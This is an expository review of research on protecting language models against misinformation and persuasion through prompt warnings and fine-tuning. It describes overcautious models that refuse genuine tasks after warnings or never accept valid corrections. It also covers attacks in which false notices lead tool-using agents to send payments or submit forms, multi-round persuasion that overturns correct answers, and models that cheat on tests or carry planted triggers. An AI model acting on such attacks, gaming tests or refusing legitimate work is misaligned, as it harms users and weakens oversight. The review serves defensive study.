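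To study real attacks, researchers could start a few months before an election and ask volunteers for permission to record the posts in their feeds. They would still assign the inoculation at random, and the recordings would show how many misleading posts each person saw and when. Researchers should also ask people to rate true posts each time they are tested. Suspicion may fade more slowly than skill at spotting misleading posts, in which case a campaign that helped people in its first week could leave them only more distrustful by election day.

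## Does warning a language model in advance protect it?

What a language model writes depends on its parameters, which are the numbers learned in training, and on its prompt, which is the text it receives before it replies. The simplest way to inoculate a model is to put a warning or a refuted example in the prompt. This inoculation ends with the conversation, whereas in people it fades over days and weeks. It carries over to the next conversation only if someone stores the text and inserts it again or trains the lesson into the parameters.

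### Matching the human parts to a model

Most parts of an inoculation have a rough counterpart.

| In people | In a language model |
|---|---|
| Threat | A sentence in the prompt saying that misleading content may follow |
| Refutational preemption | A weakened example in the prompt, with an explanation of what is wrong with it |
| Active inoculation | The model writes its own analysis before it gives a judgement |
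| Attack message | A false claim, notice or argument later in the conversation |
| Booster | The same warning, inserted again |
| Lasting memory | Stored text that software adds to every new prompt, or fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on chosen examples |

Motivation has no clear counterpart in a language model. A model does nothing between replies, so it can't spend days looking for its own reasons, as McGuire thought people do. A warning can change only the text the model is about to produce. If a warning helps, it probably works like any other instruction. That explanation is closer to the attention account of prebunking than to McGuire's.

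Models also differ from the people in McGuire's germ-free analogy, whose beliefs had never been challenged. Their training text almost certainly contains a lot of misinformation and fact-checking, so an example in the prompt may add nothing new.

Experiments on models are cleaner than experiments on people in some ways. Researchers can test every version of a prompt on the same model in separate conversations, so nobody drops out and no control group learns from the test. But unlike testing a thousand people, putting a thousand questions to one model gives precise evidence about that model and little about any other.

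### What models do with fallacies before any warning

The benefit of a warning depends on how models behave without one. In *Mapping the susceptibility of large language models to medical misinformation*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2026) tested whether models accept medical falsehoods when a fallacious argument comes with them. Most fallacies made the models less likely to accept the falsehood, but two made them more likely to: the appeal to authority, which supports a claim by citing someone important, and the slippery slope, which predicts that one small step will lead to disaster.

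Language models already seem to treat most fallacies as warning signs, so a lesson on them probably adds little. Appeals to authority are the obvious exception, and Guo and colleagues found them in about 65% of the fact-checked claims they coded.

This gap is also hard to close. In medicine, a statement from a senior doctor is usually good evidence, so a model that learned to discount authorities would make more mistakes. The model would need a lesson like Cook and colleagues' on fake experts, which taught people to ask whether the person cited knows the subject.

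### One lesson for two models and 749 people

Guo and colleagues then tested a lesson that described 13 groups of persuasion strategies, how common each is in fact-checked claims and which tend to appear together. They gave it to OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and, in the experiment on practice and attention described earlier, to people.

The models rated 40 true claims and 240 false ones about eight events that took place after October 2023, when GPT-4o-mini's training data end. The true claims came from news outlets and official sources, and another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, wrote the false ones. The researchers told each model to answer as one of 50 simulated American adults and to rate how believable each claim was from 1 to 7.

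They compared the lesson with an accuracy prompt and with a short reminder that a persuasion strategy shows how someone communicates a claim, not whether the claim is true. They also asked each model whether it had any factual basis for judging each false claim. The table shows discernment under each briefing.

| Briefing | GPT-4o-mini, all claims | GPT-4o-mini, no factual basis | Gemini 2.5 Flash, no factual basis | People, all claims |
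|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.88 | 2.05 |
| Accuracy prompt | 0.77 | 0.24 | 1.16 | 2.17 |
| Reminder only | 1.00 | 0.41 | 1.29 | 1.96 |
| Lesson only | 1.61 | 1.30 | 0.44 | 2.15 |
| Lesson and reminder | 2.06 | 1.66 | 1.96 | 2.28 |

(The "no factual basis" columns leave out the false claims that the model reported being able to judge from what it knew.)

The lesson with the reminder produced the widest gap in every column. For GPT-4o-mini, it raised the average rating of true claims from 4.03 to 4.69 and lowered the average for false claims from 3.25 to 2.63, so the model was not simply rating everything lower.

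The reminder mattered most for Gemini 2.5 Flash. With the lesson alone, the model's average rating of true claims fell from 5.26 to 4.82, while its rating of false claims stayed at 4.38, so its discernment, the gap between the two, halved. With the reminder added, true claims rose to 5.40 and false claims fell to 3.44. The lesson alone may have lowered ratings of true claims because many of them cited bodies such as the FBI, and the lesson lists authority among the most common strategies in misinformation. A model that treated each strategy as a sign of falsehood would have rated those claims lower.

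The reminder did less for GPT-4o-mini. AUC, which depends only on how a model ranks the claims, was 0.68 with no briefing, 0.82 with the lesson alone, and 0.81 with the lesson and the reminder. The reminder moved the ratings of true and false claims further apart but didn't improve the ranking.

The models' version of the reminder also included an accuracy prompt, which asked them to consider whether the claim was accurate to the best of their knowledge. It told them to reserve skepticism for claims that were both implausible and full of persuasion strategies. The version for people was shorter and did not ask about accuracy. The result for Gemini therefore resembles Pennycook and colleagues' finding that a lesson and an accuracy prompt helped people only in combination.

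### Why the gain in models may be too large

GPT-4o had a list of persuasion strategies in its prompt when it wrote 192 of the 240 false claims. Most of the true claims were plain statements of dates, names and official figures, such as the length of the boat parade at the Paris Olympics. So persuasion strategies were probably a much better sign of falsehood in this test than they are in ordinary news. That favors the lesson, for the same reason given earlier for the lesson on emotional language.

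The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks. Guo and colleagues report a *p* value of about 3 × 10⁻⁴⁴ for the gain in GPT-4o-mini, but the 50 "people" were one model with 50 different descriptions in its prompt. The test shows that the gain did not depend on the description, but it can't establish that the gain would hold for another model or another 40 true claims.

In people, the lesson with the reminder widened the average gap by only 0.23 points, compared with 1.29 points in GPT-4o-mini. The human gain was significant only on unfamiliar claims and was just 0.04 points on familiar ones. GPT-4o-mini similarly gained somewhat more on claims it reported having no basis to judge (1.38 points) than on claims it could judge from general knowledge (1.19 points).

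People had less room to improve than the model. They rated the claims in July 2026 and could remember events such as the Olympics, while GPT-4o-mini's training data ended before those events. With the full briefing, the model's discernment (2.06) only matched that of people who had received none (2.05).

The lesson did not make people more cynical, even without the reminder. Average belief in true claims was 5.08 or 5.09 in all five groups. But 15% of the people assigned to a version of the lesson dropped out, compared with 8% of the others, so those who finished may have been unusually patient.

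Guo and colleagues also gave the attacker, GPT-4o, guidance on which strategies to combine when writing false claims, and GPT-4o-mini's average rating of those claims rose from 2.68 to 2.94. The full briefing lowered GPT-4o-mini's ratings of false claims by 0.60 on average, more than enough to cancel that increase. Since this test contained no true claims, it can't show whether the briefing improved the model's judgement or only lowered its ratings.

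### Asking the model to look for a motive

Modzelewski, Sosnowski and colleagues (2026), in *MALicious INTent Dataset and Inoculating LLMs for Enhanced Disinformation Detection*, tried something closer to active inoculation, in which the model produces the refutation itself. They call it intent-based inoculation, and it has two steps:

1. The model reads a text along with descriptions of five malicious aims: undermining public institutions, changing political views, undermining international alliances, promoting social stereotypes and promoting anti-scientific views. It decides whether the text has each aim and gives its reasons.
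2. The model receives the text again with its own analysis and a warning that the text may hide malicious intent. It then decides whether the text is disinformation.

The researchers tested five models: GPT-4o Mini, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. The material was news articles and social media posts, and they compared the method with three existing prompts that lacked the analysis and the warning. They scored each model with F1:

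F1 = 2 × correctly flagged / (2 × correctly flagged + wrongly flagged + missed)

F1 is 1 when the model flags all the disinformation and nothing else. The average F1 over five English datasets rose from 0.716 to 0.778. It rose more for articles (0.731 to 0.805) than for posts (0.686 to 0.720), perhaps because longer texts contain more evidence of their authors' aims. On posts, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B did slightly worse with some of the prompts. Across six other languages, the average gain was about 20%, and the largest was in Estonian (0.716 to 0.892).

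F1 can rise when a model becomes more suspicious, even if its judgement hasn't improved. In the worked example from the first section, Group B only became more suspicious, but if half the items were false, its F1 would still rise from 0.70 to 0.72. About half of the texts in the multilingual data were disinformation, so a model that flagged every text would score about 0.66. That is higher than the models' average without inoculation in French (0.611) and Russian (0.619). The inoculated models scored above 0.66 in both languages, but we can't tell from the scores how much of the gain came from flagging more texts.

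The descriptions of the aims may also have fit the test texts unusually well. The multilingual texts came from a collection of pro-Kremlin disinformation, and one of the five aims is undermining NATO or the European Union. An honest article that criticizes NATO could also match that description.

It is also doubtful whether this counts as inoculation, because the model analyses the same text it is about to judge, so the refutation comes after the attack. A person doing the equivalent would write down what an author wants before deciding whether to believe the article. That may be good advice, but it doesn't protect readers from texts they don't stop to analyse.

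### Acting on notices the model rates as untrustworthy

A model connected to tools can take actions as well as rate claims, for example by filling in a form or sending money. Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief*, tested whether a warning stops models from taking harmful actions of this kind.

The experiment used 196 false notices from fictional organizations. Of these, 79 asked for passwords, codes or payments, as a typical scam does, and 117 gave false information about schedules, places or procedures. Each had a genuine counterpart from the same organization. The model first rated how credible a notice was, from 1 to 7. The user then asked it to act on the notice, and it could use simulated tools to submit a form, send a payment, message contacts or add a calendar event.

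The five models were Gemini-3.6-Flash, Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Gemma-2-9B-IT and Gemma-2-27B-IT. Gemini took harmful actions on 27% of the notices it had itself rated 3 or lower, Llama on 63%, Gemma-2-27B-IT on 67%, Gemma-2-9B-IT on 73% and Qwen on 99%.

This is partly because the user had asked for the action. When users only forwarded the message and its details and left the decision to the model, harmful actions fell to 54% of their earlier level, but completion of genuine tasks fell by a similar proportion. Making the notices look more like scams, with spelling mistakes and urgent capitals, lowered the models' ratings by almost a full point but reduced harmful actions by only 4.8 percentage points.

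Bad judgement explains only part of these rates, because a model can't know that a notice about a changed polling place is false if it has no way to check. Gemini-3.6-Flash refused every scam-like request but carried out 48% of the requests based on false schedules, places or procedures, although it gave those notices an average rating of 1.70. The test also counted an action as harmful even if the model warned the user while carrying it out.

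The rating question itself protected the model. Without the question, harmful actions rose by 15 percentage points on average. Any study that asks for a rating first therefore probably underestimates how often a model would act on false information in ordinary use.

### A bare warning against worked examples

Kanaan and colleagues used a 44-word warning to tell the model that messages about urgent deadlines, account verification or fees are a common route for fraud, and that it should verify such claims through an independent official channel before acting. They compared this with two longer messages that each combined a warning with misleading examples and a refutation. The examples in one were written like news reports, while those in the other addressed the reader directly, as the test notices did. They also tested a message on an unrelated subject to see whether extra text alone made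 a difference.

The table shows how often each model carried out the harmful action.

| Model | No rating question | Rating question | Rating and warning | Rating and report-style examples | Rating and direct examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 98% | 75% | 53% | 62% | 63% |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 91% | 83% | 79% | 81% | 82% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 99% | 97% | 99% | 99% |
| Gemma-2-27B-IT | 97% | 72% | 52% | 56% | 57% |
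| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 48% | 29% | 7% | 16% | 11% |

The warning significantly reduced harmful actions in every model except Qwen. Neither kind of example did better than the warning in any model, even when the examples had the same form as the attacks. Both did significantly worse than the warning in Llama.

Worked examples had their best result in an earlier, smaller experiment by the same team. The researchers wrote 20 notices, and each model answered each one five times. One message added a short example to the warning and labelled the techniques the example used. In the example, a county office supposedly required voters to reconfirm their registration within 60 days. Gemma-2-27B-IT carried out 77% of the harmful actions with no intervention, 44% with the warning alone and 23% with the example added. But adding the example made almost no difference in Gemma-2-9B-IT (36%, against 38% with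 the warning alone), and Llama did worse with it (32% against 20%).

A refuted example is the core of an inoculation, so this is poor evidence that inoculation works on models as it does on people. The examples may have failed because the models' training data already included such scams, or because the automatically written examples were poor. The researchers wrote the short example that helped one model themselves, so a well-chosen example might help more.

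Kanaan and colleagues also tested whether such messages improve how Gemma-2-27B-IT, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-OSS-20B rate the credibility of genuine and machine-written news-style texts. Most messages changed how readily the models gave low ratings more than how well they separated the two kinds of text. A message unrelated to misinformation lowered Gemma's ratings of genuine texts by 0.30 points and of machine-written texts by 0.19. The machine-written texts were supposed to be misleading, but two people who checked 150 of them found none that was verifiably false. The test therefore measured whether the models could tell genuine texts from machine-written ones, not whether they could identify false claims.

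### What the warning cost

A warning that stops a model from helping at all would also stop harmful actions, so the genuine notices are used to check whether the model still helps. The table shows how often each model completed the genuine task with and without the warning. It also gives d′, calculated from Kanaan and colleagues' figures using the formula in the first section. A refusal to act on a false notice counts as a hit, and a failure to act on a genuine one counts as a false alarm.

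| Model | Genuine tasks, no warning | Genuine tasks, warning | d′, no warning | d′, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 96% | 78% | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 99% | 97% | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 100% | – | – |
| Gemma-2-27B-IT | 99% | 92% | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 89% | 48% | 1.8 | 1.4 |

(Qwen's d′ is undefined because it completed every genuine task.)

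By this measure, none of the four models got better at acting on genuine notices rather than false ones. The warning made them act less often on both kinds, as Group B did with true and false items. The fall in d′ for the smaller Gemma depends on only about four genuine tasks, so it could easily be due to chance. Gemini's fall is much clearer. It acted on genuine notices 60 percentage points more often than on false ones without the warning, and 41 points more often with it.

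The warning and both sets of examples helped all five models distinguish false notices from genuine ones in their credibility ratings, even Qwen, which still acted on nearly every notice. PERIL's video on collective blame produced a similar gap in people between recognizing manipulation and resisting it.

The lost tasks are partly due to the warning, which required models to verify claims through an official channel when none of their tools could do that. A model that followed the instruction strictly could only decline or ask the user to check. A tool for looking up an organization's real notices would make the test fairer and would probably be a better defence.

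Whether the warning is worth using depends on what share of notices are false. With the warning, Gemini takes 22 fewer harmful actions per 100 false notices but completes 41 fewer tasks per 100 genuine ones. If one notice in 20 is false, 1,000 notices include 50 false ones and 950 genuine ones, so the warning would prevent about 11 harmful actions and about 390 useful ones. That might be acceptable for a model that can empty a bank account, but not for one that mostly books appointments.

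### Training the refusal in

Fine-tuning could protect a model in later conversations because it changes the model itself. Kanaan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-IT on 249 false notices, each paired with a refusal, and 249 genuine ones, each paired with the requested action. In one false notice, a university announces that it has closed and that students must reapply for financial aid by 5 p.m. The genuine counterpart is an invitation to register for a volunteer fair.

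The researchers trained a control version of each model only on genuine requests. They repeated the training three times and tested the models on 204 real attacks, taken from fact-checkers' archives and scam text messages, and on 203 genuine requests.

| Model and test | Harmful actions, untrained | Harmful actions, control | Harmful actions, trained to refuse | Genuine tasks, control | Genuine tasks, trained to refuse |
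|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, rating question | 77.5% | 97.2% | 27.3% | 99.5% | 96.6% |
| Llama, no rating question | 92.2% | 97.9% | 70.9% | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| Gemma, rating question | 86.8% | 98.7% | 15.5% | 99.3% | 83.9% |
| Gemma, no rating question | 93.6% | 98.7% | 43.8% | 99.5% | 99.0% |

With the rating question, training reduced harmful actions far more than any warning had, and Llama completed only slightly fewer genuine tasks. This is the study's only evidence of protection that doesn't need a warning in every prompt. But without the rating question, which is how most people would use a model, the trained Llama still carried out 71% of the harmful actions. Its results also varied so much between training runs that the difference from the control could be chance.

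The control models, trained only on harmless requests, became more likely to act on attacks than the untrained models. Ordinary training to use tools may therefore weaken a model's resistance, in which case comparisons with an untrained model would look better or worse depending on what else the training contained.

Combining the two defences did not help much. Adding the report-style examples to the trained models' prompts reduced harmful actions further, to 12.9% for Llama and 7.4% for Gemma, but it also reduced the share of genuine tasks completed to 76.0% and 71.6%. The researchers advise against the combination.

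This training resembles inoculation only in part. Every refusal used the same sentence, which said that the message showed signs of being false or a scam and told the user to verify it. It didn't explain what was wrong with any particular notice, so the training included refusals but no refutations. The tests also used the same set of tools as the training.

### No test with moral arguments

None of these studies used moral arguments. Omar and colleagues tested medical falsehoods, Guo and colleagues news claims, Modzelewski and colleagues articles and posts, and Kanaan and colleagues notices. All of this content was factually true or false, even if the model couldn't check it.

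The defences depend on a claim being factually checkable. The warning told models to verify a claim through an official channel, but no such channel exists for the premise that people ought to prevent suffering whenever they can. The reminder in Guo and colleagues' briefing told models to judge whether a claim was factually plausible, which doesn't help when an argument's facts are correct but its reasoning is flawed.

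The experiment proposed earlier for people, with matched pairs of sound and flawed moral arguments, would be easier to run on models. Researchers could present each argument in a fresh conversation, preceded by a warning, a refuted example, an unrelated text or nothing, and ask the model which step it rejects. They should use several models, since in experiments by Guo and colleagues and by Kanaan and colleagues, the same message helped one model and harmed another. They should also include sound arguments for unpopular conclusions, because a warned model that rejected those as often as the flawed ones would only have learned to refuse to change its answer.

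## Does training a language model on refuted manipulation protect it?

Kanaan and colleagues' fine-tuned models refused more scams, although their training data included no explanations of what was wrong with the notices. Other researchers have tried to include such explanations.

### The case for immunizing models

Sander van der Linden, whose research on inoculating people is influential in this field, made the suggestion in a 2026 commentary in *The Lancet Digital Health* with Yara Kyrychenko, a doctoral student at Cambridge. They were responding to a study by Omar and colleagues that tested 20 models on medical falsehoods. The Lancet's *Large language models and misinformation* reports that the models fine-tuned for medicine did consistently worse in that study than the general ones, so extra training on a subject apparently doesn't make a model harder to mislead about it.

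HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren't immune to medical misinformation* quotes the commentary's proposal that developers fine-tune a model on false health claims while a prompt instructs it to produce misinformation. Van der Linden and Kyrychenko predict that this could improve the model's grasp of what health misinformation is, making it more likely to tell the truth or push back when someone later asks it to be helpful. This method, called inoculation prompting, differs from inoculation in important ways covered below.

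In *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025) proposed a method closer to McGuire's. They argue that models learn particular false facts and also the patterns of misinformation, such as vague attributions ("some experts believe"), invented citations and questions with a false premise ("When did the government admit the cover-up?"). Deleting false claims from the training text would leave these patterns in place, and a model that has never seen a falsehood has not learned to reject one. Developers also commonly train models toward the replies that human raters prefer, but raters reward truth alongside helpfulness and other qualities, so the signal for truth is weak.

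Raza and colleagues therefore propose adding false claims to the fine-tuning data, as 5–10% of the text. Developers would label each claim as false and include a correction based on a fact-checker's explanation. They would store the claims separately so that nobody mistakes them for facts, draw them from many subjects and languages, and add "boosters" when new falsehoods appear.

### What the reported gains measure

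Raza and colleagues combined 1,611 false claims about politics, health and science with 30,609 ordinary question-and-answer pairs, so 5% of the examples were false claims. They tested four models on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and on 200 false claims kept out of the training.

| Model | TruthfulQA accuracy, before → after | False claims rejected, before → after |
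|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 38.2% → 47.6% | 41.5% → 68.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | 35.1% → 48.3% | 43.0% → 74.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.3% → 55.8% | 47.5% → 79.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 44.7% → 58.2% | 51.0% → 82.5% |

Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell by only half a point on average. In Mistral-7B, larger doses raised the rejection rate further, to 83.5% at 10% of the data and 85.0% at 20%. But at 20% the MMLU score fell from 58.4 to 55.2, so Raza and colleagues recommend 5–10%.

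Raza and colleagues also trained a model on health claims alone. It rejected 84.2% of new false health claims, 68.5% of false science claims and 61.8% of false political claims. They don't report rejection rates for each subject before training, so the size of the transfer is uncertain. If the untrained model rejected political falsehoods at close to its 46% average across all subjects, training on health raised that rate by about 16 points. That would still be more protection than they suggest when they warn that a health-only vaccine would not protect against political falsehoods.

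The main weakness is that the 200 test claims were all false, so a model that rejected every claim would score 100%. The training data could easily teach that habit, because every claim in them was also false and the truthful examples were questions about a passage, which look quite different. A model would do equally well in training whether it learned to recognize falsehood or only to say "this is false" to every claim.

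TruthfulQA is a better check because the model has to answer questions correctly. But many of its correct answers are themselves denials, such as that nothing happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, so a habit of denial could also raise a model's score. Raza and colleagues warn that a heavily immunized model might refuse to discuss vaccines at all, but they did not measure how often their models rejected true claims. Testing the models on two hundred true claims about the same subjects would have been enough to show whether this was a serious problem.

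The comparison also lacks a model fine-tuned on the ordinary pairs alone. Kanaan and colleagues' control models became easier to exploit after training only on harmless requests, so harmless training data can also change the result.

### Four rounds of persuasion

Rejecting a claim once is easier than holding out against someone who keeps arguing. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, tested the harder case with 1,236 yes-or-no questions. Some were general knowledge and some medical, and the rest asked whether a social media post was hateful. Each test went as follows:

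1. The model answers the question. Only correct first answers count.
2. The model receives a message arguing for the wrong answer. The message repeats the false claim or supports it with apparent evidence, a trustworthy source or an emotional appeal. GPT-4o wrote these arguments and had permission to invent facts.
3. The researchers ask the original question again, separately, and leave this exchange out of the conversation so that it can't affect later rounds.
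4. They repeat the second and third steps until the model has received four messages.

The separate question matters because a model may reject an argument in its reply and still change its answer. Robustness is the percentage of initially correct answers that stay correct through all four messages.

The researchers ran every kind of message in seven versions, one plain and six with an added tactic. Three of the tactics were attributing the message to a supervisor, attributing it to someone from the model's own group, and adding statistics. A fourth was a prompt instruction that gave the model low self-esteem.

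Before any training, GPT-4o-mini kept 71.7% of its correct answers against the plain versions, and Llama 3.2-3B kept 3.5%. The six models were weakest on medical questions, averaging 18.0%, compared with 43.5% on general knowledge. Asking models to state their confidence with each answer made them less robust in 12 of 18 combinations of model and subject. By contrast, Kanaan and colleagues found that asking for a credibility rating made models less likely to act on false notices, so asking a model to reflect is not a dependable defence.

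### The training example

Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on 400 cases in which it had given up a correct answer, and tested it on 100 others. Each training example has four parts, which one of their own examples illustrates:

- *Question:* Can cradle cap make a baby's hair fall out? (The correct answer is yes.)
- *Persuasive message:* A comforting passage invites the reader to imagine the relief of knowing that cradle cap is harmless and does not cause hair loss.
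- *Named tactic:* The model's reply labels the technique, such as an appeal to authority or manipulation with statistics, and calls it rhetoric that doesn't alter the facts.
- *Answer kept:* The reply ends by repeating the original answer.

The labels cover only the six added tactics. The cradle cap message was a plain version without any of them, so the reply says it uses "no special persuasive tactics" but still dismisses it. The reply to an argument built on apparent evidence does the same.

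The reply is a weak refutation because it contains nothing about cradle cap and no explanation of why the comforting passage is wrong. In McGuire's terms, the training example pairs an attack with a reminder to stand firm, but no counterargument. Raza and colleagues' corrections include counterarguments, so their training is closer to inoculation, but they never tested the trained model against anyone who argued back.

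### Robustness before and after

Huang and colleagues also tried a simple alternative to training, which was to instruct the model in the prompt to maintain correct answers against persuasive arguments. The table shows robustness averaged over the three subjects and the different versions of the messages.

| Model | No defence | Instruction in the prompt | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.1% | 95.0% | 98.6% |
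| Mistral 7B | 35.7% | 72.1% | 79.3% |
| Qwen 2.5-72B | 33.1% | 59.5% | 63.1% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 39.2% | 41.8% | 41.4% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 13.1% | 39.2% | 13.7% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 9.1% | 24.5% | 11.5% |

(The researchers tested the fine-tuned Qwen 2.5-72B only on the plain versions, so its gain is less certain than the others.)

Fine-tuning made GPT-4o-mini resist nearly all manipulation and more than doubled Mistral's robustness, but it barely changed either Llama model. A single instruction, without training, produced most of the gain in GPT-4o-mini, raising its robustness to 95.0%. In Llama 3.3-70B, the instruction worked far better than the training. With 100 test questions per model, differences of a few points between the last two columns could be due to chance.

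It is unclear why training failed on some models. The researchers suggest that the cause may be differences in the models' earlier training and architecture, and the small number of examples. OpenAI's service fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, while the researchers trained the other five models themselves, so GPT-4o-mini's result may reflect a better training procedure rather than a model that learns better from this training. The format could also matter, because each training example contained one message, whereas the test delivered up to four in succession.

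The training also made the models less accurate before any persuasion. Each model was tested only on questions it had originally answered correctly, but after training GPT-4o-mini got 94.2% of them right and Mistral got 91.9%. When the models also had to state their confidence, Mistral's figure was 79.1%. The robustness measure doesn't include these losses because it counts only the questions a model still answers correctly before persuasion.

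The researchers checked that no test question had appeared in the training data, but they did not hold out any tactics. The training set mixed examples from all seven versions, and GPT-4o wrote the arguments for both training and testing, so a model could have learned to spot GPT-4o's style of persuasion. The results show protection on new questions, but it may not extend to a tactic or persuader that was absent from training. The researchers could easily test for protection against a new tactic by training on five of the tactics and testing on the sixth.

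### The cost of never changing an answer

In Huang and colleagues' data, every argument supports the wrong answer and every reply sticks with the original answer. The simplest rule that fits these examples is never to change an answer. A model that followed this rule would score 100% on their test, but it would also ignore a user who pointed out a real mistake.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma 2B on arithmetic problems in which the user always proposed a correct solution and the model confirmed it. The model learned to confirm wrong solutions too. Training on refuted manipulation, in which the user is always wrong, will probably teach a model to disagree in the same way.

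How much this matters depends on who challenges the model, and when. Suppose that the question has two possible answers and that someone argues against whichever one the model gave. Let *w* be the share of challenged answers that were wrong, R the share of bad arguments that the model resists and A the share of good arguments that it accepts. Then:

correct answers after the challenge = (1 − w) × R + w × A

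| Invented model | No challenged answers were wrong | 30% were wrong | 60% were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives in easily (R = 40%, A = 90%) | 40% | 55% | 70% |
| Never changes its answer (R = 100%, A = 0%) | 100% | 70% | 40% |
| Judges the argument (R = 90%, A = 70%) | 90% | 84% | 78% |

Huang and colleagues' test corresponds to the first column, where the stubborn model does better. In ordinary use, people are more likely to object when a model has made a mistake, so *w* could be well above the model's overall error rate. If *w* is 60%, the stubborn model does worse than the one that gives in easily.

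Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal showed in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) that training a model only to resist persuasion made it worse at accepting helpful corrections, and that training it only to accept persuasion made it worse at resisting. They then trained models to do both. They generated branching dialogues between models, some leading toward the right answer and some away from it, and trained models to prefer the reply that ended up correct. These models were better at resisting misinformation and did best overall on a mixture of good and bad persuasion.

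That result is the best reason to think the conflict is avoidable. It also makes the design of the later fine-tuning experiment hard to defend, since Huang and colleagues could have included cases in which the model starts out wrong and someone corrects it. The omission matters for contested judgements, such as those in their hate-speech questions. After training, GPT-4o-mini kept at least 96% of its answers to these questions against every version of the messages. But the researchers say that high confidence on this material reflects a strong first opinion rather than a clear fact. A good argument should sometimes change the model's answer to such questions.

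Balanced training also has a limit for this purpose, because deciding which change of mind to reward requires a known right answer, as in trivia. Most moral questions do not have one.

### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting, the method that van der Linden and Kyrychenko recommend, addresses a different problem. Training data sometimes teach a model something unwanted along with something useful. Developers add an instruction to each training prompt, telling the model to produce the unwanted behaviour, and leave the training answers unchanged. When they remove the instruction after training, the model shows much less of the unwanted behaviour than if it had been trained without the instruction.

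Two teams published the method under this name in October 2025. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, which normally teaches a model both habits. When every training prompt began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered in English after training, often still in capitals.

Researchers have applied the same method to more serious problems. Fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can make it hostile or deceptive on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues found that telling the model during training that it was "a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced this effect, while the model still learned to write insecure code. Wichers and colleagues used the method on programming answers that pass a visible test by cheating. A model trained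 with suitable instructions wrote more correct solutions and cheated less than one trained without them.

Tan and colleagues propose that the instruction works by making the unwanted behaviour less surprising to the model. Training pushes a model's parameters harder when the model gave the training text a low probability. For a single choice to which the model gives probability *p*, the push on that choice's score is proportional to 1 − *p*. If a model would answer in Spanish 1% of the time normally and 99% of the time when told to, the push toward Spanish is 99 times as strong without the instruction as with it. With the instruction, the model can therefore fit the data without changing its general behaviour.

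Several results support this account. Tan and colleagues taught a small model to answer in capitals when told it was "Alice" and in Spanish when told it was "Bob". Instructions that relied on these associations worked as inoculations only after this training. Wichers and colleagues found that instructions which drew out more of the bad behaviour before training tended to prevent more of it afterwards, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five tests.

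The exception was the base version of Qwen 2 7B, which had not yet learned to follow instructions. None of the instructions made it cheat before training, yet they reduced cheating afterwards. It may have begun to follow instructions during training. If it did not, the explanation is incomplete.

### Why inoculation prompting is no test of resistance

Inoculation prompting shares a name with psychological inoculation, but nobody tries to persuade the model. The threat is the training data, and the method protects the model by making it learn less from them. The data contain no refutations, and the model is normally tested afterward on ordinary requests, without hostile arguments. Wichers and colleagues did run one experiment involving persuasion, but the model was the one persuading. They trained it on rude, persuasive replies from Reddit and studied how to make it less rude.

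Their arithmetic experiment comes closest, because it measured how often Gemma 2B agreed with a user's wrong solution. Most instructions telling the model during training that the user was correct made it agree less often afterwards. But the users stated their wrong answers without arguing for them. The inoculation also undid a habit created by the training data, which differs from making a model firmer than it was at the start.

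This casts doubt on the benefit that van der Linden and Kyrychenko predict. A model inoculated against Spanish goes back to English, the language it would have used anyway. By the same reasoning, a model trained on false health claims under an instruction to misinform should end up about as truthful as before. Some of Wichers and colleagues' models did become better at programming, but the researchers attribute this to useful skills in the training answers, such as correct syntax. False health claims would teach few such skills. Nobody appears to have tested the prediction, so it could still be right, but a test would need to include a comparison with a model that has not had this training.

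The method has practical limits too:

- *Wording:* In the arithmetic experiment, one instruction told the model to behave as if the user's solution was correct. Replacing "behave" with "respond" removed much of the benefit.
- *Knowing the problem:* Instructions that name the wrong behaviour do little. Against a hidden trigger planted in the data, Tan and colleagues' instruction had to mention a trigger, though it didn't have to identify it.
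- *Reversibility:* Some prompts still bring the unwanted behaviour out. Telling an inoculated model that it writes insecure code could make it broadly misaligned again.
- *Refusals:* *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that instructions to give harmful advice or act maliciously often failed to draw out that behaviour, perhaps because the models refused harmful requests. Its best wording, after ten attempts, told the model to play "a villainous and wicked advisor".

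The last limit applies directly to the health proposal, because a well-trained model refuses instructions to produce medical misinformation.

### A sound test with moral arguments

No one has tested this training against a careful moral argument. A test could use flawed and sound versions of the same argument, as proposed earlier for people and for warned models, but it would also need some further features.

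The training should leave out some fallacies so that researchers can test the model on them. For example, they could teach a model to explain arguments in which a word changes its meaning or an option is missing, and then test it on the step from "one household's rubbish does the river no harm" to "it does no harm if every household dumps its rubbish there". The explanations should say what is wrong with the argument, which Huang and colleagues' replies did not. The test arguments should come from different people or models than the training arguments, so that the model can't succeed by recognizing the author's style.

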